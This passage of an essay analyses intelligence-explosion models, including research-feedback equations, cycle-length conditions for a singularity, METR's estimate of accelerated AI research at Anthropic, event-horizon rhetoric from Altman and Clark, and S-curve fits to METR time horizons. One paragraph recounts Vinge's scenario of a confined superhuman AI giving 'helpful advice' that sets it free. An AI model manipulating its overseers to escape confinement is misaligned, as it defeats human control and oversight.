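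If the number of researchers never changes, percentage growth is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as technology advances. Now let AI do the research. Let A be the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into research labour, and let C be the amount of computing power. The AI workforce is then L = CA, and substituting it into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, this is the growth law from the previous section with exponent r = 1 + λ − β, so r exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which divides percentage growth by 2^β. Progress accelerates if the extra workers more than make up for the harder ideas.

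Suppose λ is 0.7. If β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If β is 0.9, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 15% longer. AI is improving AI in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first. The curve in *AI 2027*, on which each doubling takes 10% less time, requires λ to exceed β by about 0.15.

The model assumes that AI can already do research as well as people can. Because A is efficiency, the amount of AI labour explodes without the AI becoming more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

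### Why the length of a cycle matters

In these continuous equations, every improvement speeds up research the instant it appears. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test the improved system first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* works out what changes when the loop runs in separate cycles.

Take the hyperbolic case, where growth depends on the square of A, and start at A = 1. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one year. In the version with yearly cycles, each year adds A² to A, which gives

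1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442

after five years. This is absurdly fast, and faster than any exponential, but it is finite. It will be finite after a hundred years too, because there have been only a hundred cycles and each one added a finite amount. The same holds for any rule about how much a cycle adds. If cycles have a fixed length, or merely a minimum length, there is no finite-time singularity.

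For a singularity to occur, the loop has to run infinitely many times before some date, so the cycles have to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the nth cycle takes 12/n months, the cycles last 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months and so on, shrinking towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. If each cycle instead takes half as long as the one before, at 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, the total approaches 24 months. The paper proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the cycle lengths add up to a finite time and the gains from the cycles add up to infinity.

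Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for missing the other. If cycle times shrink as 1/n and each cycle multiplies A by 2^A, growth is extremely fast but there is no singularity. If cycle times shrink as 1/n^1.01 and the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A, there is a singularity, because infinitely many cycles fit before a fixed date and their gains, though shrinking, add up without limit.

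A shrinking doubling time on a chart shows that growth is faster than exponential. It can shrink because cycles get shorter or because each cycle adds more, but only shorter cycles can lead to a pole, a date at which the quantity becomes infinite. If growth is 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continues, the quantity grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is finite on every date, although the first few months look like the start of a hyperbola.

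Generation times seem unlikely to approach zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but that is a small part of AI progress, and the gains from it would probably run out quickly if nothing else changed.

### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which cycles do shrink fast enough. Computing speed had been doubling on a regular schedule, thanks to human engineers. Suppose AI running on those computers takes over the engineers' work. When the computers become twice as fast, so do the engineers, and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the rest take one year, six months, three months and so on:

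2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. In the standard model, this corresponds to r = 2, which requires no stepping on toes (λ = 1) and no fishing out (β = 0). The assumption of no fishing out doesn't fit the history of chips, since each doubling has needed more labour and capital than the last.

But with one change, Solomonoff's generous assumptions give exponential growth. If no doubling can take less than three months, because a factory needs that long to make new chips, the first four doublings still take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, and every later doubling also takes 0.25 years. At the end of year four the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed grows 16-fold a year. The table also gives the results for two other minimum doubling times.

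| End of year | No floor | Floor of one month | Floor of three months | Floor of one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | infinite | 64 | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | none | 262,144 | 512 | 16 |
| 6 | none | about 1.1 billion | 8,192 | 32 |

All four columns have the same value at the end of year three. Someone who had recorded every doubling up to then would still need to know about chip factories to tell whether the next three years would bring an eightfold improvement or a 270-million-fold one.

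The Forethought paper describes an explosion in a similar way. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It grows faster than exponentially while AI shortens the cycles, then becomes a much steeper exponential once the cycles can't get any shorter. Later it levels off under some ceiling.

### The tasks that AI cannot do

Economists raise another objection, about weak links. Speeding up some tasks in a research project cannot fully make up for slowness in others. If a project has ten equally long tasks and AI does nine of them instantly, the project goes only ten times faster, however good the AI becomes at those nine. This is why Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made full automation the condition for explosive economic growth.

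In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) builds the objection into a model of AI research. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli notes that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The new model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing power yields on those tasks.

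If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can multiply the output of the human researchers by at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how well one task can substitute for another. When σ is 0 there is no substitution, and automating 90% of tasks allows a tenfold speed-up, as in the example above. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the same 90% allows a speed-up of about 370-fold. So the force of the weak-link objection depends heavily on a number that economists know only roughly.

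An explosion can happen in this model without full automation, but only if two conditions are both met. The share of tasks left to people must shrink fast enough that those tasks never limit overall progress. Efficiency must also improve fast enough, because otherwise a fixed supply of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

Tadepalli uses recent data to estimate the returns on efficiency and capability, where a return of 1 is the break-even point. He estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the factor of 2 needed to keep up. His estimate for the return on capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. When he drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading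 this as a probability, since the ranges only span the published estimates.

The more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had the lower return in 80% of draws. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

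The capability figure may be too high. It is derived from METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and that research tasks vary in length as METR's do. Under those assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. But AI fails some tasks shorter than its horizon, and it does worse on work that calls for judgment. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments, which could be another weak link. Because the model's equations are continuous, an explosion in it means a true pole, where growth becomes infinite in finite time. A minimum cycle length would remove the pole.

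### What people have measured

Code is the easiest thing to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people. An eightfold increase in code does not imply an eightfold increase in research, and even faster researchers do not speed up progress proportionally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about an eightfold speed-up in labour to double the overall pace. In the standard model, with nothing else changing, that corresponds to a λ of one third.

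The factor of two that influenced the AI 2027 forecasters comes from METR's attempt to measure the pace of progress itself, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. For well-specified tasks, they compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

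The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that the score has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when every developer's models are included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration is not real.

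It is harder to say how much of the speed-up comes from the loop. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

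Epoch AI offers another explanation for part of the record. It found that progress since 2023 had sped up on three of four measures. Overall, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models is two to three times as steep. For the first year or so, a new method that steepens the slope once looks much like the start of an intelligence explosion, but a feedback loop should keep making the slope steeper after that.

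Outsiders can't fully check METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate, so the case for acceleration depends on including unreleased models. If METR is right, the loop is already stronger than at least some specialists predicted. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

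Anthropic has turned this idea into a threshold in its safety policy, called "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when progress runs at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company said it "may imminently" do so.

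A twofold speedup in research is a far more precise threshold than an "explosion", but it is hard to say when it was reached if estimates of the speedup run from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

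### From a doubled pace to a date

If the pace of AI progress doubles and stays doubled, each year will bring two years of progress at the old pace. This is not yet an explosion, because the curve keeps the same shape. It can still matter a great deal. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a constant tenfold speed-up, which would bring a decade of progress each year without an explosion.

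The word "explosion" adds to METR's number a prediction that the pace will rise because of the progress it has produced. We can see how much depends on this prediction by supposing that the pace is now exactly double the old one and counting progress in years at the old pace.

| What happens to the pace | Progress over the next two years |
|---|---|
| It stays at double | 4 years' worth |
| It doubles steadily every year | about 8.7 years' worth |
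| It doubles after every 2 years' worth of progress | unlimited |
| The same, but each 2 years' worth takes at least three months | 8 years' worth |

The unlimited case is Solomonoff's loop with a first cycle of one year. If no cycle can be shorter than three months, the loop produces slightly less progress over the two years than a pace that doubles every year.

Forecasters have filled this gap in different ways. In Cotra's "naive extrapolation", the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects it by 2030. Lorica relays METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence for compounding, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. However, METR (2026) judged from tests in September that Claude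 Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, so people may still be a bottleneck.

The image of a feedback loop also doesn't help predict where the process would end. An intelligence explosion could stop at the limits of current chips, of neural networks or of the available training data, well before it reached the limits of intelligence itself. Discussions sometimes assume that it would continue to those final limits, which leads to a very different forecast of what AI could do afterwards.

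The Forethought paper suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. These figures are missing but easy enough to collect. If the pace of progress keeps rising while generation times stay the same, each cycle must be adding more, and growth of that kind does not become infinite in a finite time.

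## The event horizon: the claim that what follows cannot be foreseen

"Singularity" can mean the point past which forecasting fails. People who use the word this way sometimes call that point an event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Other accounts of the singularity predict its date by fitting a curve or explain its cause as a feedback loop.

### Three claims under one word

Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about the risks of AI, divided ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

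| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can date future inventions fairly precisely |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything that happens afterwards |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

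Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose, for example, that someone extends the historical trend in computer chips to 2099. If superhuman AI arrives before then and makes the future unpredictable, nobody can know that the trend will continue. If it sets off an intelligence explosion, chips will improve far faster than the trend predicts.

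People still confuse the three meanings of "Singularity". Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, writes that AI helping to build better AI "is what the word Singularity was always about", but Yudkowsky says the original meaning was the event horizon.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" was used this way before Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer whom Yudkowsky credits with it. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, who had died the year before, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how accelerating technology seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

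"Essential singularity" is also a technical term. At a pole, a mathematical function goes to infinity. Near an essential singularity it has no limit, finite or infinite, and however close you stay to the point, the function comes arbitrarily near to every possible value. An essential singularity would suit a claim about unpredictability much better than a pole. But Ulam was paraphrasing, so we can't tell whether von Neumann meant the term technically.

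Vinge first used the idea in print in a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine Omni, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave a cause missing from Ulam's recollection, which was that technology would create intelligence greater than ours. He called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science fiction writers had noticed it first, because their most careful extrapolations kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

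Vinge's argument rested on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Machines that did the same at much higher speed would leave us as far behind as we left the animals. Vinge wrote that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or even a day after the event.

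Vinge was much more definite about when the singularity would come than about what would follow. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, mainly because computer hardware had improved so steadily. He could predict the timing without predicting what came after, just as a driver can see a fog bank ahead without seeing into it. If he was wrong, he expected hardware performance to start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. The speed of individual processors did stall in the middle of that decade, but manufacturers kept total computing power growing by running many processors in parallel.

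### What a black hole is like

Vinge doesn't mention black holes where he defines his term, but others have used them to explain it, not always correctly. For example, ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* includes a description of Vinge's idea that refers to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole". The edge of a black hole is its event horizon, and the singularity is inside.

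The event horizon is the boundary around a black hole that nothing, not even light, can cross from the inside. The singularity is where the equations of general relativity give infinite values and stop working. Outsiders cannot observe what happens inside the horizon, but physicists can calculate what happens to a traveller falling from the horizon towards the singularity with the same equations they use outside.

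Crossing the horizon of a large black hole is uneventful. Gravity pulls harder on the traveller's feet than on the head, but this difference at the horizon shrinks with the square of the black hole's mass. For a black hole with the mass of ten suns and a traveller two metres tall, the difference is about 20 million times Earth's gravity. At the horizon of the black hole in the centre of our galaxy, which has the mass of about four million suns, it is about a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity. No instrument the traveller carried would register the crossing. The traveller could never return, though, and would reach the singularity within little more than a minute.

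AI's "event horizon" might mean a point we can't see past, a point of no return, or a point we could cross without noticing. The first is the obvious meaning for a claim about forecasting, but being unable to see the future doesn't prevent us from forecasting it. We never receive light from the future, with or without AI, and we still forecast eclipses centuries ahead because we have a theory that holds. Forecasting fails when the theory fails, and in a black hole that happens at the singularity. Vinge's line about discarding models matches the singularity, and the horizon adds nothing to it.

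### "We are past the event horizon"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He used the metaphor to suggest that the crossing is uneventful and, it seems, that it cannot be reversed. Fortune (2025) took his horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and Altman did describe current AI research as an early form of self-improvement. He also called technological progress "one smooth curve", so the essay contains all three of Yudkowsky's schools.

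Altman's later statements are hard to reconcile with his 2025 one. In July 2026 he said "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). On a podcast released on 6 December he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, 2026). A traveller who has crossed the horizon but not yet reached the singularity could truthfully make the 2025 and December 2026 statements, but not the July one. He probably uses the phrases loosely.

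Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the claim to economists and policymakers in "Inside the Event Horizon", a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on 17 October 2026. In the text, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he says "The singularity is here" after quoting Vinge's sentence about discarding models.

Clark offered evidence from several fields:

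- In mathematics, AI has produced solutions to long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and the Jacobian conjecture.
- Biologists have used AI to design viruses from scratch, and drugs designed largely by AI are in trials.
- AI systems increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely, without a person controlling them.
- Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

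He also cited a score of roughly 94% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) objects that such figures measure performance on particular tests, not scientific discovery or gains across the economy.

The mathematics is better evidence than the test scores, because people had failed for decades to solve those problems. It shows that AI can make discoveries. Clark concludes more broadly that science as a whole will speed up, but his examples don't measure its overall pace. They also aren't evidence about whether anyone can foresee what comes next, since the list would look the same if forecasters had predicted every result on it.

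### Moves and outcomes

The main argument for unpredictability is an analogy with chess. To predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, you would have to play as well as it does. By the same reasoning, only a mind that matches a superhuman AI could predict what that AI will do. Yudkowsky calls this the strong claim of the event-horizon school.

The argument is right about the moves, but a spectator who can't guess a single move can still predict who will win. In the Elo rating system that chess players use, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score (with a draw as half a win) of

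E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player's expected score against an equal is 50%. With a lead of 400 points it is 91%, and with 800 points, 99%. As the gap in skill widens, the stronger player's moves become harder for the weaker one to anticipate, but the result becomes easier to predict.

Vinge reasoned this way himself when he argued that keeping a superhuman AI locked up was impractical. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. Over the years, he wrote, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge predicted the escape without knowing what the advice would be.

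However, the outcome is easy to predict in chess because the rules fix each player's aim and the weaker player is the only opposition. If we don't know an AI system's aim, we can infer from its skill only that it will probably achieve that aim, whatever it is. If several systems of similar strength have different aims, our forecast is again near 50%. Uncertainty about aims and the balance of power makes outcomes unpredictable, rather than greater intelligence alone, and forecasters can study both the aims and the balance of power.

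### Forecasts from inside the horizon

Clark and Altman both make many forecasts. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) reports that Clark told the IMF audience that an internal Anthropic model projects the US economy will grow from just over $30 trillion to as much as $44 trillion by 2030, or about 10% a year. 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a Chinese profile of Clark, reports that he also predicted a billion virtual scientists, compared with about ten million human researchers today.

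Clark quotes Vinge on discarding our models and then relies on an economic model. His forecasts would not be justified under Vinge's definition of the singularity, but they are under his own, milder one. He means progress so fast that people find it hard to keep up, which reduces how far ahead they can forecast but doesn't make forecasting impossible. Suppose a forecaster can foresee ten years' worth of progress at the old pace. That covers five calendar years if the pace doubles, and one if it rises tenfold. Under Clark's definition, a forecast for 2030 therefore needs more caution than a four-year forecast used to.

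According to Stanciuc, Altman said in December that the order of coming discoveries would probably be very unpredictable "but the trend seems certain". This is much like predicting the result of a chess game but not its moves. The position is reasonable, but it contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out foreseeing trends as well.

His use of history is harder to defend. In 2025 he reassured readers that "if history is any guide" people would find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. According to the account of the December podcast in APPSO's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), he now thinks history is no longer a reliable reference. He may have changed his mind, but if so, his earlier reassurance needs a new argument.

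Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman also wants governments to limit how far AI can outstrip people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". This is the most useful version of the idea because it treats foresight as something people still have and could gradually lose as the gap in intelligence grows, so people could measure the loss.

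### How to tell whether we have crossed it

Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. The black hole analogy makes this worse, because a traveller can't detect crossing the event horizon. If life would also feel normal after the singularity, then the fact that it feels normal now is no evidence that the singularity hasn't happened.

Forecasting records offer a better test. Forecasters can give ranges that they are 80% sure will contain some measured quantity a year later. If their confidence is justified, about 80% of the results will fall inside. If AI has made the future unforeseeable, far more results should fall outside, or the forecasters should have to widen their ranges until they are useless. If forecasts made after the supposed crossing do about as well as earlier ones, over the same length of time and on similar questions, then AI has not made the future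 unforeseeable in this sense.

The record since June 2025 is short, but it mostly counts against Altman's event-horizon metaphor. In the same essay he predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and it did. Of the forecasts described earlier, Ajeya Cotra's median for METR's time horizon was too low, and the AI 2027 scenario was too fast for 2025. These forecasters misjudged the speed of progress, but they could correct that by changing a number in their model without replacing it. These forecasts concern AI itself over a year or so, and foresight about its effects on society could fail sooner.

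The larger disagreement is about 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, found that about 80% of each group it surveyed expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The survey didn't cover economic output, but an American economy nearly 50% larger would be hard to reconcile with that answer. Clark's claim about science can be tested against research productivity, which he says has been falling for half a century while the number of researchers grew. If AI has changed this, discoveries per unit of research effort should stop falling and start to rise.

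### Which regularities to distrust

The event horizon metaphor is most defensible as a warning that a pattern can hold for centuries because of a condition nobody thought to mention, then fail when that condition changes. Until now, humans have done all the research behind technological progress. Any trend that depends on the number of researchers, how fast they think or how long they take to train is suspect once machines do the same work.

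Forecasters can follow this advice and still use models, because the equation behind the old trend line may still hold when the trend line fails. In the standard research equation from the previous section, the pace of progress depends on the number of researchers raised to the power λ. Clark's billion virtual scientists would multiply the research workforce by about a hundred. If each is as good as a human scientist and nothing else changes, progress speeds up about 25-fold when λ is 0.7 and not quite fivefold when λ is one third. That range is wide, but it depends on λ, which economists can try to measure.

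The warning also does not apply to many regularities. Cells will still take time to divide, and concrete to set. It is harder to judge regularities that depend partly on people, such as how fast a technology spreads. Analysts at the Forecasting Research Institute expect growth to stay modest partly because electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. Clark thinks AI could spread unusually fast. In Bhatt's *Bangkok*, an interview for the IMF's magazine, he gives coding as an example: AI improved slowly and then, from about 2024, upended software engineering very quickly. But software firms could adopt it without building anything, which a factory that has to replace its machines can't do, however intelligent the AI that draws up the plans.

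## Walls, plateaus and S-curves

People who doubt that AI progress will explode often rightly point out that nothing grows forever, but a forecaster also needs to know when growth will stop and how suddenly. Three common metaphors for a limit imply different answers.

### Three pictures of a limit

If AI progress hits a wall the way a vehicle does at full speed, each new model will improve on the last by the usual amount until one doesn't improve at all. Forecasters can't predict such a stop from past gains, so they need other evidence, such as how much training data is left.

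A climber feels the slope ease before reaching a plateau, and percentage growth on an S-curve likewise slows before the ceiling. On a logistic S-curve with ceiling K, the percentage growth rate at level y is r(1 − y/K), where r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. The rate has fallen by a tenth at a tenth of the ceiling, and by half at the inflection point, which is half the ceiling. If AI progress follows this curve, the next model should be better than the current one, but by a smaller percentage than last time.

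In the third picture, progress is a stack of S-curves, with a new method of building AI taking over when the old one runs out. Ray Kurzweil describes technology in general this way. Models built with the old method improve less and less until the first models built with the new one jump ahead. Before that jump, the releases look just like a plateau. The forecast depends on whether another method is coming, which can't be inferred from the old method's curve. A correct claim that a particular method has hit a wall can therefore lead to a bad forecast about AI.

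### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

The general formula for an S-curve is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−t₀)))

where t₀ is the date of the inflection point. Long before that date, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so we can ignore the 1 and get

y ≈ K e^(r(t−t₀)) = (K e^(−rt₀)) e^(rt)

Well before its inflection point, a logistic S-curve is nearly an exponential with starting value K e^(−rt₀), where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the time of the inflection point. We can estimate the growth rate and the starting value from early data, but many pairs of K and t₀ give the same starting value. Multiplying the ceiling by 100 and moving the inflection point later by ln(100)/r leaves the early curve almost unchanged. For a quantity that doubles every six months, that delay is 3.3 years.

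The table follows a time horizon that starts at one hour and initially doubles every six months. The two ceilings are a hundredfold apart.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 3 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 204 | 255 | 256 |
| 5 | 506 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 804 | 3,935 | 4,096 |
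| 8 | 985 | 39,590 | 65,536 |

After two years the three curves are within 2% of each other. Even in year four, the gap between 204 and 255 hours would be too small to detect with an error range as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason METR gives for not fitting an S-curve to its chart is that, with only the left side of the curve to go on, small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes".

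People who expect growth to continue face the same problem. If our measurements are too rough to detect a 10% drop in the growth rate, the ceiling could be only ten times the present level even though the data look exponential. Ten times is 3.3 doublings, or about a year's growth at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Data that look exponential can therefore rule out a ceiling near the present level, but they provide very little evidence about higher ones.

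### A ceiling built into the score

Many AI tests have a known ceiling, because no score can exceed 100%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes them.

Saturation can make steady progress look like a plateau. For example, a test might contain only tasks that take people eight hours, and each new model might have twice the time horizon of the last. Under the simplified formula from the first section, with b equal to 1, a model with a horizon of h hours scores h/(h + 8).

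| Horizon in hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |

Every step is one doubling. The score rises by 9 points at first, by 17 in the middle and by 9 again at the end. The scores alone show an S-curve with its inflection at 50%, a shape that comes from the test. Similarly, a model that scores 94% on FrontierMath, the figure Jack Clark cited in October, can gain at most six more points, however much better it gets at mathematics.

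METR's time horizon has no theoretical upper limit, but METR can measure it only as far as its tasks allow. When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reports. To find where a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it had almost none left. The estimate therefore became too uncertain to use, rather than flattening at 16 hours as a test score would have.

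### The Wharton curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that the ceiling was already showing in METR's data. They fitted an S-curve to the 50% horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They found its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. METR had tried the same kind of curve in 2025 and put the inflection far in the future.

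The S-curve fitted the 15 points with a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The horizons in the data were at most a few hours, so the errors must be in minutes, which makes the typical miss about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential. But the comparison has the same flaw as the 2025 attempt to fit a hyperbola to METR's chart. The Wharton team fitted its curve in plain time and METR fitted its own in logarithms, so scoring both in plain time favours the S-curve. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable constant, which makes a close fit easier. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are "not directly comparable", and that they scored every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

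They also offered a more interesting model, which gives a reason for the slowdown:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" stands for what a model can do without reasoning at length and "reasoning" for what that training adds. Each follows its own S-curve, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. According to the authors, base ability grew exponentially until adding more data and larger models became too expensive, and reasoning then took over, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This fit had an error of 204, but the authors warn that comparing it with METR's curve is not rigorous because it has additional constants.

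Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about S-curves that multiply each other. If k curves have evenly spaced inflection points, their product grows as e^(kx) before the first inflection, where x is time, then slows at each inflection and flattens after the last. With three methods, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. Growth from a fixed set of methods can therefore only slow, and keeping it steady requires a continuing supply of new ones. Ge and colleagues say that only people who know the field can judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming.

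### Did they make a forecast?

The paper's stated goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and it calls continued exponential growth plausible. Critics who treat its curve as a confident prediction are therefore somewhat unfair. But the paper also projects its two-part model to January 2029 and argues in its conclusion that the growth "is not exponential". An S-curve with a fitted inflection point has a definite ceiling, so we can check whether later models stayed under it.

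An S-curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. The fitted curve passed close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, so it was lower at its inflection point in June. Its ceiling therefore can't have been much above four and a half hours.

METR had already published a higher reading. On 19 December 2025, more than seven weeks before the preprint's date, it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of about five hours. That model is not among the 15. On 20 February, 11 days after the preprint's date, METR added Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even the bottom of that model's error range was above the ceiling. METR had switched to a larger set of tasks between the two additions, which changes the horizons somewhat, but not by enough to make the curve fit.

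Data on the growth rate had supported the same conclusion months earlier. On a single S-curve, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and by the inflection point the growth rate has halved. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, so doublings were getting faster during the period when the fitted curve required them to slow down.

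The two-part model held up a little longer. Its curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5 onwards, it would have reached about seven hours by July. Opus 4.6 passed that in February, so both the two-part curve and the exponential it was meant to challenge were too low. By November the newest models could do about a week of work, though on a different set of tasks.

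### A forecast that was too low without a ceiling

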